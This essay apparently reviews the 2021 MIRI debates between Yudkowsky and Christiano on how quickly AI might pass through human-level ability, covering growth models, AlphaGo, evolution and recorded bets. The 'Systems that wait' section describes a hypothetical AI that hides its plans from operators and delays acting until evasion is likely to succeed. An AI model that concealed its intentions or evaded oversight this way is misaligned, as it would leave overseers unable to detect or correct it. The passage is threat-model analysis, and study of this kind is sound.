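Christiano answered that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about systems "containing 90% of the technology". He expected the world-ending prototype to be preceded by systems that could do practically the same thing. An engine that lacks one vital part does nothing, but that is consistent with his view if engineers first add the part while the engine is still small and inefficient. Cotra added that Christiano expects continuity only in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile.

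In the log of 22 to 24 September, Bensinger argued that how good the first working version is may simply be a fact about the technology. If some undiscovered algorithm can do scientific reasoning at human level without enormous computing power, then it exists whether or not ships and bridges improved gradually. He could not see why such cases should tell people much about AGI. Shulman replied that they are evidence of how much progress tends to come from single ideas. When thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, including in computer science, the small advances usually average out and very large single jumps are rare. He said a huge algorithmic leap just as AI began to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

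Shulman's point is a good reason to think an algorithmic leap is unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out, because rare jumps do happen. Christiano's own estimate of a roughly one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is consistent with this.

When MIRI published the log in November, readers argued about whether GPT-3 had been a jump. Matthew Barnett plotted language models' scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text, and found that GPT-3 was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that nobody had used this curve to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Both observations can be correct, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a smooth measure may hide abrupt changes in ability. But Christiano's claim was about usefulness, and he said he was happy to make predictions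 about revenue, the work AI does or any benchmark. A trend in text prediction is weak evidence for his claim unless it carries over to those measures.

Yudkowsky's most direct reply to the crossover argument concerned self-improvement. Christiano had written that AIs that were mediocre at improving themselves would come before any that were very good at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations an average of less than one remains at 0.999, compared with about 22 million at 1.001.

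In this view, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come a month or an hour before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky said the difference between a month and an hour hardly mattered under anything like current conditions.

Growth can still be slow just past the threshold. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. A chain reaction can still explode because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI self-improvement involves a training run of several months, a system just past the threshold will improve slowly.

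The comparison also leaves out the human researchers. AI was already improving every year before it contributed anything to its own development, so its own contribution adds to growth that is under way. A commenter on LessWrong proposed a simple model of this. Writing x for the quality of AI, H for the speed at which humans improve it and R for how efficiently AI improves itself, the model is:

dx/dt = H + R·x

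At first x grows along a nearly straight line, and later it grows exponentially. The crossover comes when R·x equals H. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes ten years to get from zero to the crossover. The same amount of progress then takes about 5.8 years, and the same amount again takes about 4.2. The change to exponential growth is complete but gradual, with no jump at the crossover. Christiano said this was the right kind of model to discuss, though he expected growth after the crossover to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

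Another reason Yudkowsky expected a short passage was that developers might push a system well past the threshold at once. He imagined somebody assembling the parts of a general intelligence and finding that it worked. They could make it 100 times larger with 100 times as many chips, and it could run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a brain. It might then be able to design a better mind than its makers could. Christiano thought developers would want general ability so much that they would accept high costs and slow systems to get it early, so it would first appear in a weak form. Yudkowsky considered this "very plausibly true", but he did not think it followed that developers would need another five years to get anywhere interesting after the result excited people and they put 100 times more computing power into it.

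How much this matters depends on how much money is still uncommitted when the weak system appears. Somebody can suddenly multiply the computing power by 100 if the decisive project is small, but not if companies are already spending nearly all they can on AI.

### Systems that wait, and prototypes off the main path

One of Yudkowsky's thresholds comes from an AI's incentives. He wrote that before there is an AI that can act while hiding everything from its programmers, there will be one, which might come only two hours earlier, that can hide only 95% of what its acts mean. The earlier AI will not start anything, because it does not want operators to catch it. An AI's ability to hide may therefore grow gradually, while its behaviour changes suddenly when it becomes confident of success.

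A made-up example shows how steep the change could be. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and operators stop it if they notice any one of them. An AI that hides each step with 95% reliability would complete the plan about 0.6% of the time, while one with 99.9% reliability would complete it about 90% of the time. An AI that values its chance of acting later would have good reason to wait at 95% reliability and much less reason at 99.9%.

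Yudkowsky expected some signs beforehand. A less capable AI might partly understand its situation and avoid things that operators would label as bad. He thought operators would most likely be pleased that it had learned what they dislike. If they recognised the danger and stopped to work on alignment, he expected that they would fail and somebody else would go ahead.

The crossover argument only partly answers this, because Christiano was arguing about how useful AI is, and a system that is waiting for a chance to act can still be useful. Its research output might rise smoothly for years, as he predicted, while the operators learn little about what it will do at the end. But waiting is risky for such a system, because developers may replace it with a successor that has different goals. This gives it some reason to act early, when it is more likely to fail visibly. The slower the progress,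 the more systems will face that choice before one of them is sure of success. A longer human-level period would therefore improve the chance of a warning, although it would not make any particular system's work trustworthy.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the decisive system would come from the best-funded part of the field. He said the world-ending AI might be a strange prototype, as peripheral to the field's spending as the Wright brothers' aircraft was to all spending on transport. Somebody might spend $1 billion on computing power for the approach that leads to AGI before anybody else has spent $100 million on it. On 15 September he connected this with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of secrets, meaning things that people could find out but few yet know. He thought Christiano was assuming that the field had no secrets left and that every profitable approach already had several well-funded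 competitors.

He thought this was possible. AGI might come from extending work that had already made people rich, and he could also imagine, with a little more difficulty, that it would arrive while people were still rushing to profit from that work. He expected everybody to die in that case too. But he did not accept that people should assume by default that AGI would arrive this way.

Christiano answered that sudden leads come from neglected fields, when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, as with Go. He thought that even those leads amount to only a few years of progress. By the time AI could automate its own development, he expected any newcomer to be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's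 whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky didn't trust investors to be that thorough. On 20 September, when share prices were falling because of the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, he remarked that he had been reading about those troubles for several weeks. Financial markets have far more participants than AI does and are far easier to join. He asked why AI investors should see everything coming if even financial markets react late and abruptly to public news. The next day Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The episode is too small to support either view. Christiano's view also doesn't depend on investors having perfect foresight,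 because it is enough that several well-funded groups are working close to the approach that succeeds.

By the end of the first evening, Christiano thought he understood why they struggled to find a bet. As he saw it, Yudkowsky thought somebody might come from nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but did not expect anybody to do so with an AI that earned a lot of money, because regulation and general sluggishness would limit its earnings. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the world-ending system would also be the first to pass some threshold. It might be the first to improve properly with more computing power, to find the core of generality, or to have a multiplication factor above 1. Christiano called all of these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them.

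Cotra and Christiano later argued that regulation mattered less than Yudkowsky thought. Officials can keep AI out of housebuilding and medicine, but they rarely decide which tools a company uses to design chips, write software or organise deliveries. AI could have large effects in those industries first, including the ones that make better AI.

### Two hours or two years

On 21 September Cotra suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky might not differ much about how abruptly the technology itself would improve. She recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI could go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was in the middle of a foom, or in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up the Go program AlphaGo. "A couple years is basically what Paul believes", she said. She asked each of them how he would spread his probability between two hours and two years. Her impression was that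 Christiano ruled out the short end, while Yudkowsky considered the whole range possible. She also thought that much of their disagreement was about what earlier systems would have done to the world.

Christiano confirmed that he was "basically at 'no way'" on a two-hour foom. He said that an AI that can foom in two years would come before one that can foom in two hours. Yudkowsky replied that they surely agreed on that. They disagreed about whether the gap between the two would be more than two years. If so, somebody could start the slower foom and finish it before the faster AI existed; otherwise, the faster AI would overtake it.

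So the "slow" side of this exchange was defending a passage of a year or two, which overlapped with Yudkowsky's range. He could imagine a "2-year or 3-month period" in which people had strange, half-genius systems, though he said that it might not happen at all. This period could be as long as Christiano's year after the takeover, or longer, but Christiano had a reason to expect one, while Yudkowsky only thought it possible. Yudkowsky expected governments to go on refusing to let such systems build houses, and the AGI to start its own economy afterwards.

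Someone who hoped to use AI for alignment research would have a short time to do it on either view. Yudkowsky and Christiano had touched on this a week earlier, when Yudkowsky said it would help only a tiny bit if people admitted he was right six months before the end. "I care a lot about the 6 months before the end personally", Christiano replied. Yudkowsky wasn't sure what he would do with those months, but thought he might have worked something out by then.

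One commenter on the published log described a path between the two views, in which years of gradual progress could end in a very short final stage. They expected at least 100 cases by 2030 in which a model 100 times larger abruptly gains some ability. Foom would be one unusually large case that set off others. They gave perhaps a 33% chance that, once this started, the rest would follow within a few days.

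### How long the first run would last

Christiano expected the time an AI would take to foom, if people left it to improve itself, to fall smoothly as AI gets better. His natural guess was that this time halves each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that could foom in two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that would take two years. For it to arrive within two years of the slower AI, the time would have to halve about every eight weeks.

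The same graph gives an estimate of how long the first successful run would last. The calculation here is an illustration and does not appear in the logs. Assume that somebody starts a run at every date, and that each run keeps the system it began with, apart from what that system does to itself. Let F(s) be the time that a system from date s needs to foom, and let this time halve every h months:

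F(s) = F(0) · 2^(−s/h)

A run that starts at date s finishes at s + F(s). Waiting a month before starting costs a month, but it also gives a better system and a shorter run. Waiting pays while the saving is larger than the delay, and the two balance when:

(ln 2 / h) · F(s) = 1, so F(s) = h / ln 2

The first run to finish therefore lasts h/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the halving time. That is about 17 months if the time to foom halves every year, and just under 6 months if it halves every four months. The table shows why other runs finish later when h is 12 months, with dates counted from the start of the first run to finish.

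| Start of run | Length of run | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months earlier | 34.6 months | month 22.6 |
| Month 0 | 17.3 months | month 17.3 |
| 12 months later | 8.7 months | month 20.7 |
| 24 months later | 4.3 months | month 28.3 |

These 17 months are roughly similar to the 12 months in Christiano's series of doublings, but this is not independent confirmation, because both figures start from the assumption that AI takes about a year to become twice as good. Runs would also finish sooner if they could use improvements made elsewhere.

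The assumption that somebody starts a run at every date is doubtful too. When Cotra asked whether existing systems had a finite time to foom, Christiano said that building one that could foom would be a big engineering project, and that nobody was doing it because the result would be uselessly slow. He also expected AI and humans together to be faster than AI alone. Developers might then have no reason to start a 17-month run, and might first let AI work alone when the run would take only weeks. The final passage would then be quicker than the formula suggests, but the human-level period would not be short, because people would have been working with these systems all along.

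Yudkowsky rejected the graph itself. He did not think GPT-3 would foom even if it had 2^30 (about a billion) times as long to think as the systems of thirty years later, the factor produced by thirty yearly halvings. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just go on producing one web page after another. But he thought this was partly because it had no inclination to foom, which he considered separate from being smart enough to do it fast. He said the question made no sense below some minimum, which he thought developers would probably not find hard to reach.

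Cotra then said the disagreement was about what happens at this minimum. The time to foom is infinite for a system that could never do it, and at some point in AI development it becomes finite. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. He felt that GPT-3 was not missing a core of generality and expected its successors to improve gradually to human level, so that even GPT-5, then hypothetical, would foom slowly if somebody asked it to. Yudkowsky expected that a successor would first need a large change in design.

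In the model, such a threshold means that no run started before a certain date can succeed, however long it lasts. Let T be the time the first system past the threshold needs to foom. If T is longer than h/ln 2, developers still do better to wait for a better system, and the result is the same as on the smooth curve. If T is shorter, the first system past the threshold finishes first, and its run lasts T. With a yearly halving and a T of three years, the first run to finish still takes about 17 months. With a T of two hours, it takes two hours, and the systems able to foom in 17 months, which the smooth curve would have produced years earlier, never exist. Nobody could predict T from the progress of earlier systems, because their time to foom was infinite.

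## The historical cases both sides argued from

If AI development contains a threshold of this kind, earlier progress gives no warning of it, so Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued from past cases whose outcomes were known. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers an analogy with another analogy, and says neither man quite avoided it. Yudkowsky had listed most of these cases in his 2013 report and found them too contradictory to settle the question. But several of them depend on premises that can be checked, and they suggest very different estimates of how long AI might stay near human level.

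### Go

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. By 2017 DeepMind had built a much stronger successor. Yudkowsky regarded these programs as a sharp break in the trend. Christiano thought he was overestimating the break, and gave figures on 21 September. Christiano called the successor AlphaZero, but his figures come from the paper on AlphaGo Zero.

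Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better, and one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. That was roughly on trend, and the best humans were only one or two stones stronger. But the successor to that version gained about another eight stones, and Christiano initially estimated that it was about six years ahead of the trend.

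Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. Somebody might have looked back, he said, and adjusted the measure until events seemed predictable. The obvious measure to him was Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%.

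Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference of about 230 points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, so nobody had designed it to make AlphaGo look normal. But when he redid the calculation in Elo, the jump became larger. Programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and some more for how the ratings were made, and at first estimated a lead of seven to nine years. His overall best guess was ten.

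The ratings should be treated with some caution because nobody can test a gap of 3,200 points directly. At that gap, the weaker program should win about one game in 100 million. The figure is the sum of smaller gaps between intermediate programs, and Christiano said that self-play exaggerates the differences at the top. Even so, ten years of progress is about the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts as a substantial discontinuity, and Yudkowsky was right that something unusual had happened.

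Christiano explained AlphaGo's success by saying that very few people had been trying to build better Go programs. DeepMind put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into earlier programs, and he thought most reasonable ways of relating progress to spending would have given roughly the right answer. Yudkowsky replied that one can always tell such a story afterwards. He did not recall the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that it was about to beat the professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't disagreed with them. He said he would be impressed if Christiano had predicted the result himself. Someone could have used Christiano's explanation to make a forecast in 2014, but only if they knew how much DeepMind was about to spend.

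For the human-level period, the time programs spent near the level of the best players matters more than the total jump. A gap of one or two stones is 230 to 460 Elo points, so at the old rate programs would have needed 14 to 28 months to get from the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to the level of the best humans. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after five months, and Go programs then became much stronger than him. If AI research went the same way, people would have a few months with systems about as good as the best researchers. Christiano accepted that if AI that improves AI were like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast". He did not expect it to be like AlphaZero, because large jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes important and more people work on it.

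### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky put most weight on human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, and natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. Yet selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced a single ability that also works in nuclear physics, metallurgy and chemistry, which our ancestors never needed. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change to a design can make it far more general. He thought AI developers could come across such a change before less general systems had time to transform the economy.

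Astral Codex Ten turns this into a rough estimate of time, though it calls the comparison very forced. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, and animals began evolving about 500 million years ago. If AI research began in 1955, the same fraction of its history is about one year. The estimate depends almost entirely on where one starts counting. Starting from the beginning of farming, about 10,000 years ago, gives about 12 hours instead.

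Christiano replied in "Takeoff speeds" that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees gained little by being slightly better at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could remain unused for a long time. Traits under selection change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would already have had one. AI developers do care about usefulness, so Christiano expected them to find such improvements early.

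He also claimed that his explanation limits how much anybody should learn from the chimpanzee case. Let p be the probability that, even if intelligence generally improves smoothly, evolution would still produce a jump because it was selecting for something else. The theory that intelligence has a threshold can predict the jump with a probability of at most 1, so:

P(jump | threshold) / P(jump | smooth) ≤ 1/p

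If p is one half, the evidence can at most double the odds of a threshold. Someone who started with a one in five probability of a threshold would end no higher than one in three. If p is one in twenty, the same person could end at about five in six.

Yudkowsky thought p was low. He wrote that theories that explain away the few contrary examples often aren't very probable, and that Christiano had not shown what the curve for AI should look like instead. He agreed that AI might follow a somewhat different path because people were optimising for generality. But he saw no reason to assume that the path would go through systems general enough to double the economy but not to improve themselves.

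Christiano persuaded Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that human evolution deserves little weight. That seems right on the question of how long a human-level period would last. Human evolution does show that a small change to some design can produce very wide ability, and Christiano's reply doesn't refute this. But developers who test for usefulness at every step may reach that design while it is still weak and expensive, and evolution is no evidence about how long they would then take to improve it.

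### Brain size, elephants and dinosaurs

On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his view depended on humans differing from chimpanzees mainly in something other than brain size. He said that if the difference were mostly size, the world would be very different, and his views on takeoff would change too. Christiano guessed that it was mostly size, or more exactly the number of neurons. If he is right, human intelligence came largely from more of what earlier primates already had, and AI might approach human level in a similar way as developers enlarge their models.

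Yudkowsky asked why elephants weren't as intelligent as people. Their brains weigh three or four times as much as human brains, so a few more connections would need relatively little extra energy, and they don't share the human difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies. Large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains even earlier. He concluded that hominids must have had better neural algorithms, which gave them more intelligence for each added neuron.

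Christiano answered that elephants use their large brains to control large bodies, and he thought they had far fewer synapses than humans. Evolution also doesn't produce every useful trait that an animal could support. Birds have small, efficient, clever brains, but primates never evolved such brains, although they would benefit from the same efficiency.

In 2014 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, though twice as heavy as a human's, had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. So elephants are a poor example of an animal without human intelligence whose cortex matches ours in neurons. The count supports Christiano's preference for cortical neurons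 as the measure. It doesn't explain why elephants never evolved more cortical neurons, or show how much human brain circuitry also changed.

Christiano pointed out that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds, and any threshold seemed to him to come well before the split between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said one would expect this if intelligence depended on algorithms. Cotra observed that Yudkowsky had argued for new algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major one between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that his model didn't require the second in the same way, and apologised for misreading her question. He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits during the human stage, though he held this less firmly.

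This weakens the evolutionary case for a short passage through the human level. If the important algorithms are tens of millions of years old, they first appeared in animals of modest intelligence, whose brains then grew over a long period. Cotra thought Christiano expected AI to develop the same way, with the major inventions coming at a low level of ability, followed by a long period of scaling and routine adjustments. To defend the sudden step, Yudkowsky has to rely on the weaker part of his argument, about what changed in the last few million years.

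Christiano also compared chimpanzees with people. He extended the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans down to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, which gave an intelligence about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. He thought this was roughly right, allowing for culture. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones. This is a good objection, and the extrapolation also goes too far beyond the human range to be strong evidence.

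### What intelligence was good for before it won

On 4 November Yudkowsky returned to the evolutionary comparison to ask when general intelligence becomes an advantage. He supposed that brains produce something called G, and that an animal needs a great deal of it to outperform specialists. Humans did not travel faster than cheetahs until they had built machines. He imagined an investor who owned the cheetahs and could copy any successful competitor. Until very late, that investor would have studied falcons and improved muscles and tendons, with no reason to copy humans. In the same way, AI companies might spend heavily on profitable specialised robots while a less profitable line of research led to AGI.

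If Yudkowsky was right, alignment researchers would lack useful systems as well as time. General AI would exist for a while without beating specialised tools at anything people wanted, then become good at almost everything shortly before it became uncontrollable. He said that, on a strict analogy with human history, AGI might become able to build better robots one hour before it could take over the world, though this was not his median estimate.

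Christiano objected that nothing early humans could do would have made natural selection better at designing cheetahs, whereas a mediocre general AI could take over some of the work of the people who design AI. He thought such an AI would be "spectacularly valuable for accelerating R&D", especially AI research, years before it could do anything decisive. Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could replace people in designing better robots, the world was about to end or already had.

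Christiano has the stronger argument here. The cheetah story shows that an ability can be useless for running until late, but nothing in it corresponds to an ability that helps its own designers. He conceded that humans, with no close competitors, looked more like Yudkowsky's picture of a single winner. Their nearest rivals were tens of millions of years behind, a gap he thought reasonable for evolution but very unlikely between companies.

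In late September he had also guessed at why humans were the first species to go through a foom. He thought they were intelligent enough to do it over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to improve their brains noticeably. If human culture had developed more slowly, a cleverer species would have overtaken them, and if it could have developed faster, a less clever ancestor would already have gone through a foom. He was applying his crossover argument to the past, where he was less sure of it because natural selection does not aim at a foom.

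Jaan Tallinn suggested that culture might be the crux of the disagreement. On the gradual view, human brains only reached the point at which knowledge could accumulate, and the accumulated knowledge then made spaceships possible. He asked whether AGI would soon work directly from physics, without human culture, or would depend on that culture for at least another decade. If it did, its progress would have to go through institutions that people could watch and influence.

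### Steve Jobs's successor

Yudkowsky also argued from differences between individuals. On 28 September he said that Steve Jobs could not find anybody 90% as good as himself to run Apple, even with almost unlimited money to offer. A successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would pay $100 million for somebody who could do 80% of what he did. Yudkowsky himself had spent years writing essays in the mistaken hope that they would produce more people like him. He reasoned that if there are such large gaps at the top among eight billion people with nearly the same brain design, there should be larger gaps among a handful of AI projects, and the leading project might have no close rival.

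Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had searched hard for somebody other than Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price looked healthy. Yudkowsky's source was his memory of a conversation. But Carl Shulman showed that the ordinary statistics of human ability are enough to explain the gaps. A job may require several uncommon traits at once. If five independent traits each occur in one person in a hundred, then on average fewer than one person in eight billion has all five. Large markets then magnify small differences in ability into large differences in income. Shulman said the same kind of data suggests that the developers of leading technologies are usually months to a few years ahead of their followers.

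Christiano did not see why his view should cover Steve Jobs. He expected progress in a technology to resemble past progress in that technology, and this implies nothing about how much people differ. Yudkowsky suspected him of deciding which cases counted after seeing how they came out.

Even if the gaps are as large as Yudkowsky thought, they are between one project and its rivals. A leader could be two years ahead of everybody and still take ten years to get from ordinary to exceptional ability. Large differences between a good executive and the best one could even lengthen AI's passage through the human range, because a steadily improving system would have more ground to cover. The argument is stronger when applied to what the leading project can do with its lead, since a project with no close rival has more freedom to stop at human level and use its systems carefully.

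### Innovations and industries

Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, semiconductors, solar panels, cars or genome sequencing, and thought Yudkowsky was describing something more like nuclear weapons. The two agreed that they differed partly over whether to think of AI as an innovation or an industry. An innovation is one new thing that a small group makes work. In an industry, many well-funded firms make small improvements that average out into fairly steady progress. Christiano claimed that innovations start small and turn into industries by the time they matter.

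The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 fits both descriptions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the brothers' earlier prototypes were not simply working aircraft that flew 80% slower. Christiano argued that aircraft had to become much better before they mattered, which was also why so few people were trying to build one. Bitcoin, similarly, may have had no close predecessor, but it had no market price when it started in 2009, and Yudkowsky remarked that its later rise had little effect on housing or steel. In both cases, people had years after the sudden invention to anticipate its rise. Soares later suggested that Christiano saw AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew many researchers to deep learning, as AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' aircraft, while Yudkowsky thought that equivalent was still to come.

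The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano. Yudkowsky asked whether he would dismiss it too, since one can surely find a graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano said that the bomb came closer than almost anything else to the kind of jump Yudkowsky expected of AI, but still fell far short of it. He argued that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He added that a few more years and a similar sum would then have brought a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, though not an insane one. The bomb did have a large effect from its first use, so it remains an exception to the rule that new things start out weak.

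The history of computing gave both sides evidence. Yudkowsky agreed that people had forecast solar power and computer chips well by extending trends. But in a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec correctly expected computing power to keep growing smoothly, and also expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the power needed for a humanlike mind before 2010. Yudkowsky took this as a forecast of human-level AI that failed because Moravec had left out the algorithms. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI around 2030, when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough. On either reading, a reliable hardware trend was not enough by itself to predict when AI would reach human level.

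Bensinger doubted that such histories reveal much about AGI. He argued that someone in 1800 who learned that future bombs would destroy cities could not have estimated their power from the history of steam engines and telescopes, because it depended on physics. Shah replied that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which gave a reason to expect a jump, and that he knew of no equivalent reason in AI. Without one, he would start from the rate at which other technologies had jumped, which he put at about 5%. Holden Karnofsky added that if not knowing the relevant physics were enough to make a breakthrough likely, he would also have to believe many start-ups that promised one.

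The 5% was probably too low as a general rate. A commenter on the published log looked at the histories of 50 technologies and judged that about 24% had a large discontinuity at some point. These were quick personal judgements, and the commenter marked one, the printing press, as probably wrong. AI Impacts, in a more careful study, found ten large discontinuities across 38 trends, but it had looked for trends likely to contain them, so its results don't give a base rate either. Many of its cases involved features that were only part of what people wanted, such as the height a shell could reach. Others occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been improving for years, but the first one able to cross the Atlantic without stopping was immediately much faster than any ship.

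Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a large jump at some point in its history, but the debate was about a jump close to human level. If the jump were equally likely to come in any of ten stages of development, the chance of it coming in one particular stage would be about 2.4%. He also noted that people had been working on AI for 60 years and had probably found many of the easy improvements. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that every stage is equally likely, because he had a reason to expect the jump at the point where AI becomes general. The Atlantic crossing shows how such a jump could happen without a sudden change in the underlying technology, if fully automating research requires one last ability that earlier systems lack.

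The rest of Christiano's case is a claim about where the decisive work will take place. On 4 November Yudkowsky asked him whether his view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field rather than from some neglected corner. Christiano said that something like that was definitely a "load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than the language models of 2021. The world was still spending thousands of times less on those models than on semiconductors. He said that a major application of AI that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

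## The predictions put on record, and the mathematics Olympiad bet

Arguments about elephants and atomic bombs changed neither man's mind much, and Christiano kept asking for predictions they could check. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. After two months of looking, they had one proper bet, about a mathematics contest for school pupils, and each had given a probability for it.

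### Why they could hardly find a bet

Both men forecast the next few years by extending trends. Yudkowsky summarised his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. The two stories look much alike until the world starts to end.

Yudkowsky imagined how a bet with Christiano would go. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people to surpassing them. Christiano would offer to bet that this trend would continue, Yudkowsky would answer "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", and they would have nothing to bet on. Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of benchmarks would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on terms. He expected most benchmark trends to hold, partly because researchers aim at the benchmarks,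 with occasional jumps when somebody invented something like the transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3. He considered investing a $6,000 retirement account in whatever Christiano and Shulman recommended, so that he would notice if their way of reasoning worked.

He did name some events that would favour Christiano, such as somebody spending $10 trillion on training one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. Christiano didn't expect these either. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, his 2022 post setting out the Olympiad bet, he wrote that nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He suggested less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion.

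Christiano found this frustrating. As he described it, Yudkowsky would say that the arrival of AGI would look crazy, and Christiano would object that the present world doesn't look like that. Yudkowsky would reply that it does, and that transformers and AlphaGo kept surprising people who held Christiano's view. Christiano would then offer to bet on anything. He argued that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not point out afterwards how well the world had matched his view.

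Yudkowsky answered that Christiano had the narrower view and so should make predictions first. Christiano could write down what he expected of the next five years and get credit for being right even if nobody disagreed. Yudkowsky thought that a trend might hold or might break, so he had less to predict. He also thought it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 had not surprised him, whereas Dario Amodei deserved some credit for having predicted it in advance.

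This explains why Yudkowsky had few confident forecasts, but it also limits what he can claim for AlphaGo. A view that leaves more room for surprises gains when one happens and loses a little each time one doesn't, so somebody has to count both. Christiano gave an example of such a count. Suppose he gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, the odds move towards Christiano by a factor of:

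(0.96 / 0.88)^8 ≈ 2.0

If exactly one happens, they move towards Yudkowsky by:

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)^7 ≈ 1.6

Even eight settled bets would leave somebody who began undecided at only about two to one.

Readers of the exchange also argued about what counts as a track record. Yudkowsky claimed that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had favored his views over Hanson's. One commenter denied that this was a meaningful forecasting record because the predictions left too much room for interpretation, writing "Log score or it didn't happen." A log score grades a forecaster by the probability they gave to what happened. Another commenter replied that this critic had endorsed someone who called Yudkowsky's record bad on the basis of equally informal predictions. If informal predictions don't count in Yudkowsky's favor, they can't count against him either. I. J. Good's thesis and the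 2008 debate may show who was thinking along useful lines, but without probabilities nobody can say how much credit that deserves.

### What they wrote down

The table gives the participants' own words. RH is the Riemann hypothesis, GWP is gross world product, and FSD is full self-driving. "Waifutech" was their slang for romantic companion chatbots.

| Date | Who | Words on record | What would count | Outcome |
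|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | Christiano | "we will move slowly through the human range on many tasks" | A long gap between ordinary and best human performance | In the section on the human range |
| 22–24 September 2021 | Christiano | "1/3 that RH has an automated proof before sustained 7%/year GWP growth" | A machine proof before several years of such growth | Open in October 2026 |
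| 22–24 September 2021 | Christiano, on what would surprise him in a few years | "a factor of 4 jump from some clever innovation" | One idea that does more good than four times the computing power | No agreed test |
| 22–24 September 2021 | Christiano, on a sign that he was wrong | "total investment in improving them is still small" | AI that can replace programmers but attracts little money | In the section on coding tools and investment |
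| 22–24 September 2021 | Yudkowsky, on a sign that Christiano was right | "if we get up to $10T to train a model" | One training run at that cost | In the section on coding tools and investment |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky, on another such sign | "The world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends" | World output doubling in four years | In the section on coding tools and investment |
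| 4 November 2021 | Christiano | "1/3 chance tesla has FSD in 2024" | Tesla cars that drive themselves | Below |
| November 2021 | Christiano, on the value of machine translation | "more like 2x/year than 10x/year" | Yearly growth | Below |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | "$1B/yr waifutech before we get AI freedom-of-the-road" | Which comes first | Below |
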